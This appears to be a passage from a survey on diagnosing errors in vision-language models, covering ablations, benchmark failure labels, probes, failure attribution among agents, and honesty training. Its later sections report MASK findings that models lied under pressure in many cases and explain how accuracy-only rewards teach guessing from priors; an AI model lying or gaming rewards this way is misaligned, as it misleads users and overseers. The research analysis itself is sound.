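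*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports that disabling all 21 selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 68.4 percent of the "usually" answers, while disabling the most influential single head changed only 9.4 percent. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was disabled, 85.5 percent could not be changed by disabling any one head. In PaliGemma-3B, disabling a single head changed 58.7 percent of the answers. A search that tests one head at a time could therefore find the mechanism in one model and miss it in another.

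A model may also have true backups, which contribute little until another component stops working. An ablation then underestimates what the disabled component normally does.

The opposite mistake is to credit a component with a specific role when disabling it has damaged the model more generally. One safeguard is to check the model's other abilities. In the study of false counts, direct counting stayed about as accurate as before. Another safeguard is to disable comparable components. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used the heads with the opposite effect as a rough comparison, and disabling them changed only 0.5 to 19.2 percent of the "usually" answers.

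Even when an ablation correctly identifies the component causing an error, disabling that component may not be a good fix, because it can be necessary for other questions. For example, copying a number from the prompt is useful when the user is right and the picture is unclear. If the attention heads that handle the word "usually" are disabled, a model shown a blue strawberry will mostly say that strawberries are usually blue.

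## How annotators sort the failures of current models

Researchers can't probe or patch a closed model, but they can read its wrong answers and label each one with a likely cause. In two benchmarks from late 2026, annotators attributed most failures on images to perception. This seems to contradict Veikherman and colleagues, whose probes detected the needed evidence in most cases where two open models answered wrongly.

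### The labels in Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026, tests inferences that people make at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. It has 288 tasks with an image and 234 with a video. People solved 93.1 percent of them, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 53.6 percent. Without the image or video, GPT-6 Astra solved only 6.6 percent, so the text alone is rarely enough to solve a task.

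The study assigned a main cause to each of the 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 of the models. The causes form three families. In a *perception* error, the model misreads something the scene shows. In a *latent inference* error, it misses or misreads something the scene only implies. In a *reasoning* error, it has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion.

| Family | Cause | Image failures (%) | Video failures (%) |
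|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misidentified an object, person or role | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Perception | Misread which way something faces | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Perception | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Perception | Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Latent | Missed the decisive cue | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Latent | Misread an invisible quantity from its visible trace | 6.9 | 8.0 |
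| Latent | Misread motion or sequence | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Latent | Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | All three causes | 7.5 | 2.9 |

Perception accounts for 66 percent of the image failures and 38 percent of the video failures. These shares depend on how the study defines its categories. It counts a missed cue as a failure of latent inference, but overlooking a visible cue could just as well be a failure of perception. Counting missed cues under perception would raise its share of the image failures to about 81 percent.

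Claude Opus 5, an AI model, assigned the labels using the question, a reference answer written by a person, and the tested model's answer. It did not receive the image, so it could compare an answer with the reference but could not check whether the reference was right. Three AI judges' verdicts on whether answers were correct agreed more than 95 percent of the time, but the study's comparison of those verdicts did not cover why answers were wrong.

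The models' answers are short, which makes their errors hard to sort. GPT-6 Astra's averaged 40 tokens, after about 2,900 tokens of reasoning. One question was what would have to happen to a robot for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels, but the robot was lying upside down. The answer doesn't mention the robot's position, so annotators can't tell from it whether the model failed to notice the position or noticed it and ignored it. A short answer also rarely shows that a model had its facts right, so the share of reasoning errors may be too low.

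### Failing the same task for the same cause

On each of 503 tasks, at least five models failed. For the typical task in this group, 80 percent of the failing models had the same cause of failure, and 90 percent had a cause from the same family. The study concludes that the failures are systematic and not specific to particular models.

Some of this agreement comes from the labeling method. Claude Opus 5 received the same question and reference answer for every model that failed a task, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the question is whether two more books would fit on a shelf, a wrong answer will almost always look like a misjudgment of size or fit. That cause accounts for 62 percent of the failures on tasks about objects' physical compatibility.

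But the models also agree in ways that don't depend on the labels. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from a company that helped build the benchmark, gives examples where GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. In one, the models were shown a photograph of horses pulling a plough and asked whether the chains bear the plough's weight, judging by how they "are hanging." The chains are taut, but all three answered that they hang slack.

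The models may have similar encoders that blur thin chains in the same way. They may also have learned from similar text that hanging chains are slack, in which case the wording of the question would have triggered that prior. The models' agreement makes a random error unlikely, but it fits both explanations.

### Questions that models get right only some of the time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter measure that requires a model to get all four variants right on every attempt.

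Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31 percent of wrong answers to errors about position, direction or path and 23 percent to miscounting. Rojas also reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. If visual errors occurred only on those questions, models failed on them at least about twice as often as on text-only ones.

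Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and a failure on it would seem absurd to people. The 73 percent is therefore a share of surprising failures, and the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

Kelly and colleagues designed each starting question to test a single ability, so that a failure would be diagnostic. But an ability such as counting depends on the encoder, the connector and the language model, so a failure to count doesn't identify the component at fault.

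Repeated attempts can give a better clue. In the standard design, the same image produces the same visual tokens each time, and only the word sampling is random. Suppose a model lists the five colors on a neon sign correctly in three attempts and gets one wrong in the fourth. Three correct lists are very unlikely to be luck, so the visual tokens must have contained the colors, and the fourth answer is a utilization failure. The evidence might still have been weak enough for small random differences to change the answer, in which case a better encoder could also have prevented the error. For closed models, this reasoning assumes the standard design, because developers generally don't disclose the actual one.

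Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. We'd expect this if the evidence never reached the language model, because reasoning can't restore it. But reasoning may also fail to use evidence that is there. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes often reflected an added leg or stripe, but step-by-step reasoning rarely made its answer agree with them.

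### Right answers from misread images

Annotators have more evidence when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) asked several models to explain their answers to reasoning questions about 150 images from IQ-style tests. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 41 percent correctly. The researchers then read its responses and marked errors of perception, reasoning and arithmetic.

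Annotators found a perception error in 29.0 percent of the *correct* responses (about 18 of 62), and only 54.8 percent (about 34) had no errors of any kind. The sample is small, but a benchmark that scores only final answers would have missed all of these errors.

A model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly for several reasons. It may have guessed, the mistake may not have mattered, or the answer may have drawn on visual information that the written explanation got wrong. In the last case, the "perception error" would be in the explanation, while the internal states contained the correct information.

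Kanade and Ganu's other experiments point to more than one kind of fault. The models became much less accurate at telling apart slightly distorted shapes as the shapes shrank toward the size of a single encoder patch, typically 14 by 14 pixels. This suggests the encoder was losing detail. But the models also directed only about 10 percent of their attention to the objects in question, which suggests they also had trouble retrieving what the encoder had captured.

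### Why the labels and the probes can both be right

A "perception" label records that the model's answer describes the image incorrectly. Both representation failures and utilization failures produce incorrect descriptions, so the label doesn't show which one occurred. Veikherman and colleagues used probes to separate the two and classed most errors as utilization failures.

The encoder may have lost the straight line of the plough's chains, causing the model to answer that they hang slack. Or the visual tokens may have contained the line, but the language model answered from the word "hanging." Annotators would see the same answer and assign the same label in both cases. So even if every label in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is correct, utilization failures could make up anywhere from zero to 100 percent of the perception errors.

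*HumanSightBench* filtered out ambiguous questions and checked the visual evidence so that errors would reflect limits of perception instead of misunderstandings of the task. This makes a wrong answer more likely to involve vision, but the error could still come from the encoder losing the evidence or the language model not using it.

The studies also tested different models and questions. The probes covered two older models with about 7 billion parameters each, while the labels cover the leading models of 2026. The answer to each probe question was a color, material or shape from a fixed list. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, about 49 percent of the image failures concern facing direction, size or depth. Its reviewers also rejected any task that could be answered from a sharp close-up, which removed many simple questions about attributes.

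Encoders may well preserve colors better than spatial relations, so the utilization share for colors may not hold for spatial relations. The method is also hard to apply to them, because the logit lens can search the visual tokens for a word like "blue", but no single word expresses whether a letter on a storefront would hit a stop sign if it fell.

Distinguishing an incorrect description from its cause therefore removes the logical conflict, but we still don't know how many of the spatial errors are representation failures. To find out, researchers would need to run probes on the same items. They could train a probe for depth or facing direction on other photographs, then apply it to an open model's failures on the benchmark. If the "perception" label marks errors where the model lost the visual evidence, the probe should fail more often on those errors than on the ones labeled as reasoning.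 Researchers would then need an intervention to test whether the model could use the information the probe found.

### The case that the problem is structural

*Position* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the usual design makes many spatial errors unavoidable. The encoder processes the image once, with no information about which details will be needed later. Because encoders learn by matching images to text, Gao and colleagues expect the encoder and connector to keep what is easy to put into words, such as "a cat on a table," and to discard details such as whether two lines cross. Later reasoning in text cannot recover those details.

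They limit the claim to tasks that need fine spatial detail, such as geometry, exact counting and interpreting objects that partly hide one another. They accept that the usual design works well for captioning and for answering questions about what an image contains.

Their mathematical argument compares z\*, an ideal vector with all the spatial information a task needs, with z̃, the best reconstruction of the encoder's vector from the connector's output:

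distance between z\* and z̃ ≤ encoding gap + projection gap
answer error ≤ L × (encoding gap + projection gap)

The encoding gap is the distance between the encoder's output and the ideal vector. The projection gap is what the connector loses, and L measures how strongly the answer depends on the visual information. These formulas give only a maximum error, so they don't show that any error has to occur.

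Gao and colleagues argue that there is a minimum error because no language model can get two images right if they have different right answers but produce exactly the same visual tokens. That is true, but their main assumption is only that the connector moves such images much closer together. A model can still learn to tell close values apart, such as 0.50 and 0.51.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. The Turing Eye Test has 490 images in four groups, including distorted 3D characters and color-blindness plates. Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, scored at or near zero. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the resulting accuracies on a single attempt, in percent:

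| Part trained | Hidden text | 3D characters | Color-blindness plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Connector only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| All parts | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Changing the encoder alone corrected most answers, while changing the language model alone corrected almost none, which comes close to the counterfactual test of fault. The failed training of the language model also works like a failed probe with a very large capacity, which suggests that the evidence was missing from the encoder's output or at least very hard to extract. Representation failure is the better explanation for these tasks.

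The gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. Gao and colleagues conclude that the encoder had memorized patterns specific to each task and that the design has to change. A broader set of training images might also have helped.

Accuracy on the hidden text, which blends into a detailed scene at full size, rose when the researchers shrank the image. Gao and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on coarse content. It also means that some of these failures depend on how large the letters are relative to the encoder's patches. A developer could address those failures without moving any reasoning into the encoder.

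### What would count against it

In the October 2026 test with colored 3D blocks, training only the language model fixed Qwen3.5-27B's counting of partly hidden blocks. That shouldn't happen if the design discards the spatial evidence needed for tasks like this. The animals redrawn with extra legs by Li, Li and colleagues are further evidence against a general loss, because the extra legs were still recoverable from the last layer of the language model.

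"Reasoning without vision" is also too strong a description of the standard design. The visual tokens are vectors, not words, and the language model's attention heads can access them each time it generates a token. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of retrieval, but object that the visual tokens never change in response to the reasoning.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* partly tests whether looking again helps. In four combinations of a model and an agent program, the model could crop and enlarge the image as it worked. Over 387 tasks, total failures fell from 944 to 759. Every perception and latent cause became 19 to 37 percent less common, except mistaking overlap for spatial alignment, which barely changed, from 102 errors to 101.

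The overall improvement fits the view that a single look misses evidence, although some of the agents also reasoned for much longer. The study's explanation for the remaining depth errors is that zooming into a flat picture only gives a closer view of the same projection. But people solved 94.1 percent of the image tasks using the same flat pictures, so the pictures contained the cues they needed. The models' encoders may not capture those cues, or their language models may be unable to use them.

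As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose a model whose reasoning repeatedly queries and refines the visual representation. They say no existing design fully does this, so it is not yet known whether such a model would make fewer spatial errors than one with a better encoder.

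## Evaluating a composite system part by part

An accuracy score counts every wrong answer the same, whatever caused it. An evaluation meant to guide repairs should also estimate how many errors occurred even though the visual tokens contained the evidence, how many errors a change to the language side alone would correct, and how uncertain both estimates are. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores in addition to accuracy for this reason, but scores for a whole benchmark don't describe individual errors.

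### A report on 100 errors

Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers about the colors of objects, and an evaluator runs three tests on each:

- *Evidence test:* does a probe find the right color in the visual tokens?
- *Use test:* does the answer become right if the evaluator changes only the language side, for example by increasing its attention to the object?
- *Blank-image test:* does the model give the same wrong answer with a gray image?

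These are the invented results:

| Evidence found | Corrected by the use test | Same answer with gray image | Different answer with gray image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No | No | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| All errors | | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 30 errors in the top row are the best-supported utilization failures, because the evidence was present and the language side could be made to use it. The next 30 are also utilization failures if the probe was right, but no intervention confirmed this. The 35 errors with two negative results are candidates for representation failure. In the remaining 5, either the probe missed the evidence or the answer became right by luck.

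When shown a blank gray image, the model repeated its wrong answer in 50 cases, which came from more than one of these groups. The probe had found the right color in 32 of them, which makes those 32 candidates for prior override. In the other 18, the model may have fallen back on its prior because it had no other evidence. These 18 errors belong in two classes, missing evidence and an answer from the prior, so a report that allows only one cause per error would omit one of the two. An evaluator who used only the gray image would attribute all 50 errors to the language prior and would overlook any error in which the picture itself triggered the prior.

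Imperfect tests turn these counts into ranges. Suppose the evaluator tries the probe on images whose color is certainly present or certainly missing in the visual tokens. It finds the color in 80 to 95 percent of the former and wrongly "finds" it in 10 to 40 percent of the latter. If s and f are these two rates and n is the true number of errors with evidence, then

60 = s × n + f × (100 − n)
n = (60 − 100f) / (s − f)

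With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, n is about 71, and with s = 0.95 and f = 0.4, it is about 36. The report should therefore give the number of utilization failures as 36 to 71, not 60. Chance adds more uncertainty, since another sample of 100 errors could easily give 50 or 70 positive results. Where no such calibration images exist, the report can use the bounds of Veikherman and colleagues instead.

The use test also needs a control. If increasing attention to a random part of the image corrects 8 of the 100 errors, only about 27 of the 35 corrections are evidence that the intended repair worked. The evaluator should also apply the change to correct answers and count how many become wrong.

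### Errors that either repair corrects

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, measured this kind of overlap in real models by trying two repairs on each wrong answer. In the first, a stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original model used that description to help it answer. In the second, the original model wrote the description and the stronger model answered from it. The second repair counted only if the stronger model could also answer correctly from the image.

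The published ratios are enough to work out how far the two repairs overlap. For Qwen3-VL-4B on HallusionBench, the approximate shares are:

| What corrected the error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the better description | 31 |
| Only the stronger reasoner | 11 |
| Either one | 31 |
| Neither | 27 |

Nearly a third of the errors, like the blue banana, could be fixed by either of two repairs alone, so calling them "perception errors" or "reasoning errors" would be arbitrary.

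These figures probably overstate what the repairs achieved. There were up to four attempts to correct each wrong answer, because descriptions came from two stronger models and the original model answered with and without the image. HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of changing the answer regardless of what the description said, four attempts would correct 59 percent of the errors (1 − 0.8⁴), close to the reported 62 percent. Repeating the test with irrelevant descriptions would show how much of the recovery is due to the better descriptions.

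The balance also depends on the model. On MME, a broad test of visual abilities, the stronger reasoner corrected more of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors than the better description did (47 against 38 percent), but the better description corrected more of Gemma-3-27B's (79 against 51 percent). On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning, the better description corrected more errors for all four models that Yang and colleagues tested. A benchmark's subject is thus a poor guide to what limits a particular model's performance on it. Some of these percentages rest on few errors because the study used 200 questions per benchmark.

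### Dividing the credit between two repairs

When two repairs interact, an evaluator needs a rule for dividing the improvement between them. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the orders in which one could make the repairs:

vision's share = [(vision only − neither) + (both − language only)] / 2
language's share = [(language only − neither) + (both − vision only)] / 2

Suppose accuracy is 60 percent with neither repair, 70 with vision repaired, 66 with language repaired and 90 with both. The vision repair adds 10 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 17. The language repair adds 6 or 20, so its share is 13. The shares add up to the full improvement of 30 points. But 14 of those points appear only when both repairs are in place, and averaging splits them evenly by convention. An evaluator should therefore publish all four accuracies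 along with the shares.

Ding and colleagues measured all four for two repairs, more visual tokens and step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns apply the formula to their results:

| Model and questions | Neither | More tokens | Reasoning | Both | Tokens' share | Reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, small objects | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 82.7 | +24.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, geometry | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 | +2.3 | +18.6 |
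| InternVL3.5-8B, small objects | 52.9 | 69.6 | 48.7 | 51.8 | +9.9 | −11.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, geometry | 58.0 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 60.6 | −1.1 | +3.7 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two repairs hardly interact, and the shares are a fair summary. For InternVL3.5-8B, they interfere. On small objects, adding tokens alone raised accuracy by 16.7 points, but adding reasoning as well lowered it to slightly below where it started. A developer who saw only the shares would miss that the best choice is to add tokens without reasoning.

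The shares describe these particular repairs, not the model in general. Ding and colleagues cut off reasoning about small objects at 2,048 tokens and counted a question as wrong if none of the five attempts had reached an answer by then. A higher limit might change the −11.0 without any change to the model. The choice of repair matters even more on the edited images in VLMs-are-Biased, where reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-8B far less than putting its own boxes into the prompt did. An evaluator who used only reasoning to test the language side would conclude that repairing it had little to offer.

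Each added part doubles the number of measurements, so a system with three parts needs eight accuracy measurements. Averages can also hide interactions. In the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, the gains from making three corrections separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained from making them together, but the corrections interfered with each other in individual captions.

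### When the parts are separate models

In a jointly trained model, an evaluator can rarely change one part and keep everything else the same. The connector and the language model have adapted to one encoder's vectors. A better encoder would produce vectors unlike any they have processed, so the model might get worse until someone retrained it, and retraining would change other parts too.

A system of separate models is easier to test if the parts exchange text. A detector or captioner might describe the image to a language model that never receives the image. The evaluator can log the description, correct it and rerun the rest of the system, as Nushi and colleagues did.

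In one example from Yang and colleagues, an economic graph shows where supply meets demand, and the question asks for the size of the economy at that point. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote that the curves cross at 500 and chose that answer. When it was also given a description of the graph by GPT-5.6-Luna, it chose the right answer, 400. Because the description is text, anyone can compare it with the graph.

A component can pass on a message that is true but lacks the information needed to answer the question. For example, if an image shows a blue banana and the detector reports only "banana, bowl, table", a language model asked for the banana's color may answer "yellow". The detector's report is accurate and "yellow" is the best guess from it, so both parts worked as designed, but the answer is wrong. Checking each message for false statements would not reveal this problem, because the fix is to change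 what the detector reports.

Yang and colleagues tested how much information image descriptions lose by having four models answer from their own descriptions instead of the images. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. However, the instruction asked for exhaustive detail, which a working system might not request. Overall accuracy can also stay similar while individual answers change, because a description may correct some errors and cause others.

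The loss was larger for the geometry problems that Ding and colleagues used. In its descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B left out information that it could use when it had the image, even though it was instructed to include every number and label in the figure.

### Blame among agents

Many systems now consist of several language models that act as agents, sending each other messages and using tools. Finding the agent or step responsible for a failure is called failure attribution, and it is sometimes done with a fixed rule. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), a user's agent searches the web by contacting other agents that hold documents. The rule attributes a failure to the user's agent if it never contacted an agent with a correct document, and to the document agents otherwise. The rule can be applied using only the log, but it attributes the failure to a document agent even if the request was too vague to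 answer.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026), in which one AI model builds a customer-support agent, checks for causes of failure in a strict order. If the finished agent lacks a rule that the case required, the benchmark attributes the failure to the builder, even if the agent also failed to ask the customer for a decisive detail. Because the benchmark assigns each failure exactly one cause, its totals don't show which failures had two.

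Without such rules, somebody has to read the log. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible step. It uses the counterfactual test, under which a step is responsible if replacing its action with a correct one and letting the system continue leads to success. If several steps pass, the earliest counts. This makes the answer unique, but the answer still depends on which corrections are allowed. For example, a "correction" of the first step that gave away the solution would almost always lead to success.

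In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models that read a whole log at once found the marked step in 22 to 27 percent of runs by automatically assembled teams and 3 to 18 percent of runs by a hand-built team. Random choice found it in 16 and 6 percent, respectively. ReCast, a classifier trained on a language model's internal states, found it in 45.4 and 33.3 percent.

Attribution is difficult partly because there may be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, an analyst who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed a different step from one who thought that starting with code was acceptable. The paper therefore keeps all the labels and ranks the steps by how many experts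 chose them.

AI judges disagree as well. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families gave exactly the same verdict on only 3 of 57 runs. The GPT-6 judges found a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. The study estimated the agent's chance of success at intermediate points by letting it continue from there. That chance did not drop at 9 of 12 steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of 10 that a person had blamed.

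*Who&When Pro* created 12,326 failures with known causes by replaying successful runs up to some step and then injecting an error. ReCast, trained on part of this collection, found the faulty step in 91.4 percent of the test runs. But injected errors can leave traces unrelated to the failure. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a simple classifier picked the right step in 100 percent of the runs from one agent system and 95 percent from another, even though it saw only one step's reasoning at a time and so could not compare steps. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, picked the right step in 58.8 percent of those from the first system.

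In that system, the written reasoning stopped right after the injected error. Judges trained on its labels scored almost 100 percent, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. On another benchmark, a classifier that read only the current step did better than GPT-4.1 on injected errors (65.7 against 48.1 percent) and much worse on natural ones (20.0 against 54.5). A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose real failures.

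Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure by reading a finished log. They want researchers to restore the system to the relevant moment, change only the suspected cause and rerun it from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly has the agent redo a step many times and measures how the outcomes shift. It also uses a Shapley estimate for steps that interact, but its validation relied on synthetic data.

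Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence. A researcher who compared only the copies would have trusted them, and might then have concluded that a repair had caused a difference that actually came from the faulty restoration.

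### Accountability and diagnosis

One can object that evaluating components separately doesn't matter to users. A wrong answer misleads them equally whether the encoder or the language model failed. The developer chose the parts, tested them together and released the result, so the developer is responsible, and users need the error rate of the whole system. A report on components might even help a developer shift the blame to a supplier.

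This is a good argument about accountability, which concerns who must answer for an error and correct it, whereas diagnosis concerns which change would have prevented it. A developer remains answerable for a wrong color even if a supplier's encoder lost the color information, and still needs to know where it was lost. A part can also be at fault in the counterfactual sense without anyone having done wrong. For example, the detector that reported "banana, bowl, table" may have met every requirement its supplier agreed to. Shapley shares are an especially poor basis for dividing liability because they change with the repairs the evaluator happens to try.

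*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly accepts automated labels for sorting minor failures, but requires a named person to decide any attribution that assigns responsibility to an organization. The record keeps the automated proposal separate from the signed decision.

A system's overall error rate isn't always enough for users. Suppose two systems each get 5 percent of test questions wrong, but the first fails mostly on small print and the second mostly on objects with unusual features. Someone who reads medicine labels should prefer the second, and someone who inspects products for defects should prefer the first. These users need errors broken down by situation, though they rarely need to know which component failed.

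### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor who can only send images and questions to a model can still measure error rates, compare answers on edited images, reword questions and ask for bounding boxes. *See, Think, Use*, the protocol by Ding and colleagues, requires only this access. Such tests can provide strong evidence of utilization failures, for example when a model reliably gives the right color for both images of an edited pair under one wording of the question but the wrong color under another.

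The same auditor can't establish that the representation is at fault. If the model gets every question about a color wrong, the representation may lack the color, or it may contain the color but none of the questions got the model to use it. The auditor also can't tell an encoder failure from a connector failure without access to what the encoder passes to the connector.

Hosted models add another difficulty because the same request can produce different answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay of these models may be impossible. An auditor then has to run each version of a test many times, including the unchanged one, and check whether answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

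For systems of agents, the auditor may also need the images the agents received, as well as the text of the log. *Fine-MFA* (2026) collected 270 real failures of agents that control computers or act in simulated physical environments. Annotators judged the text sufficient to explain 125 of them but also needed the images for the other 145. A developer who hands over only the text would therefore leave more than half of these failures unexplained.

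## Honesty training when the fault may lie in one component

A vision-language model that calls a blue banana yellow has made a false claim, but not necessarily a dishonest one. The claim is a mistake if the encoder lost the color. It looks more like dishonesty if the visual tokens contain the color, because the output then contradicts evidence inside the model. Training that helps in one case can do harm in the other.

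### Being wrong and lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate mistakes from lies in language models that work with text. They compare the model's statement S with its belief B, and its belief with the truth T:

inaccuracy: B ≠ T
lie: S ≠ B, with the intent that someone accept S as true

The model's belief about a fact is measured by asking about it three times in neutral terms, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise, the model has no belief about that fact and can't lie about it. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.

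On 1,500 examples, ten leading models of the time lied in 26.6 to 63.0 percent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. The benchmark uses scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but it doesn't check intent in each response.

By these definitions, a model that answers "yellow" to every neutral question about the blue banana believes the banana is yellow. Its answer is a mistake even if a probe finds "blue" in the visual tokens. Most prior overrides are also mistakes, because they occur without pressure to say something false.

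Repeating a user's false count comes closer to lying, because the models in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* had counted the objects correctly when asked directly. But a user's statement is also evidence, and the model may have changed its estimate, which is why Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that offer new evidence. A model would more clearly be lying if it told the user there were four waterlilies while still using the number three elsewhere in the same task.

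### When a readable color counts as a belief

An experiment by Hong and Quan shows that a readable signal can mean very little. They trained probes to tell, from the last text position, whether the image was a photograph or a black rectangle. In all nine models, the probes were at least 99 percent accurate at the best layer. Probes trained on randomly labeled photographs did no better than chance for three of the models, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

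Yet the probes worked equally well on Qwen3-VL-32B, which almost always declined to answer about a black image, and Molmo2-4B, which almost never did. The probes show that the two kinds of image produce different activations, but not that the model believes the image is missing. Hong and Quan call the pattern "split beliefs," but they claim only that the models register the missing image, not that the models use this signal.

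For the blue banana, better evidence of a belief would be that:

- the model answers "blue" under several neutral wordings;
- it uses the color in other tasks, such as matching the banana to a paint sample;
- altering the color information inside the model changes all of these answers together;
- the internal states don't support "yellow" just as strongly.

The first two conditions extend MASK's consistency test to images, and the third connects the behavior to an internal state. A model that met all four and still told someone that the banana was yellow could reasonably be called dishonest. To call the answer a lie, an evaluator would also need evidence of a purpose, such as the model giving the false answer only when it serves some goal. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about recolored objects without any such incentive, so their results can't show lying.

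### What a reward for right answers teaches

Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a model trains on photographs of 90 yellow bananas and 10 blue ones. Its weak encoder produces visual tokens with the right color only 80 percent of the time. The table compares three ways of answering, first with this simple reward and then with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer.

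| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yellow" | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Report the color in the visual tokens | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Say "yellow" if the visual tokens agree, otherwise decline | 72 | 2 | 26 | 72 | 66 |

Without a penalty, the best policy is to ignore the image. Even when the visual tokens indicate blue, the banana is blue in only 8 of 26 cases, because the encoder also represents 18 yellow bananas as blue. Training for accuracy therefore rewards guesses from the prior that happen to be right and punishes faithful reports of a weak encoder's output. The model learns to override its visual evidence, even in the 8 cases where that evidence is correct.

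With a penalty of c points for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). For a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 percent. "Yellow" has a 97 percent chance of being right when the visual tokens indicate yellow and a 69 percent chance when they indicate blue, so the model should decline in the second case.

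This kind of penalty encourages a model to express doubt, but it doesn't repair the component that caused the doubt. If the color is clear in the visual tokens but the attention heads fail to retrieve it, the model might learn to decline a question it could have learned to answer.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the encoder has lost the color of a blue banana, and an attempt earns 1 point for "blue" and 0 for any other answer, including that the color is unclear. If all eight attempts say "yellow," they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If one says "blue" by luck, its reward is 7/8 of a point above the average, and training makes that guess more probable.

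### Corrected descriptions

In an earlier approach, *RLHF-V* (2023), people rewrote the false parts of a model's image descriptions, and preference training made the corrected versions more probable relative to the originals. Training on about 1,400 corrected examples reduced the model's hallucination rate by 34.8 percent.

A correction describes what a person saw in the image. If the visual tokens encode blue but the description says "yellow," correcting it to "blue" teaches the model to use its evidence. If the encoder lost the color, the same correction teaches the model to write "blue" without evidence, and it may learn to assert details it can't detect. An honest description would then say that the color is unclear. The person making the correction can't tell from the text which case it is, but a developer could use a probe to help decide which corrections should express uncertainty.

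*Vision-SR1* (2025) has the model describe an image and then answer a question from the description alone. If the answer is right, the description earns a reward because it evidently contained enough information. This encourages the model to write down what it sees, but it can also reward a guess. If the model writes "a yellow banana" without getting the color from the image, and the banana happens to be yellow, both the description and the answer earn a reward.

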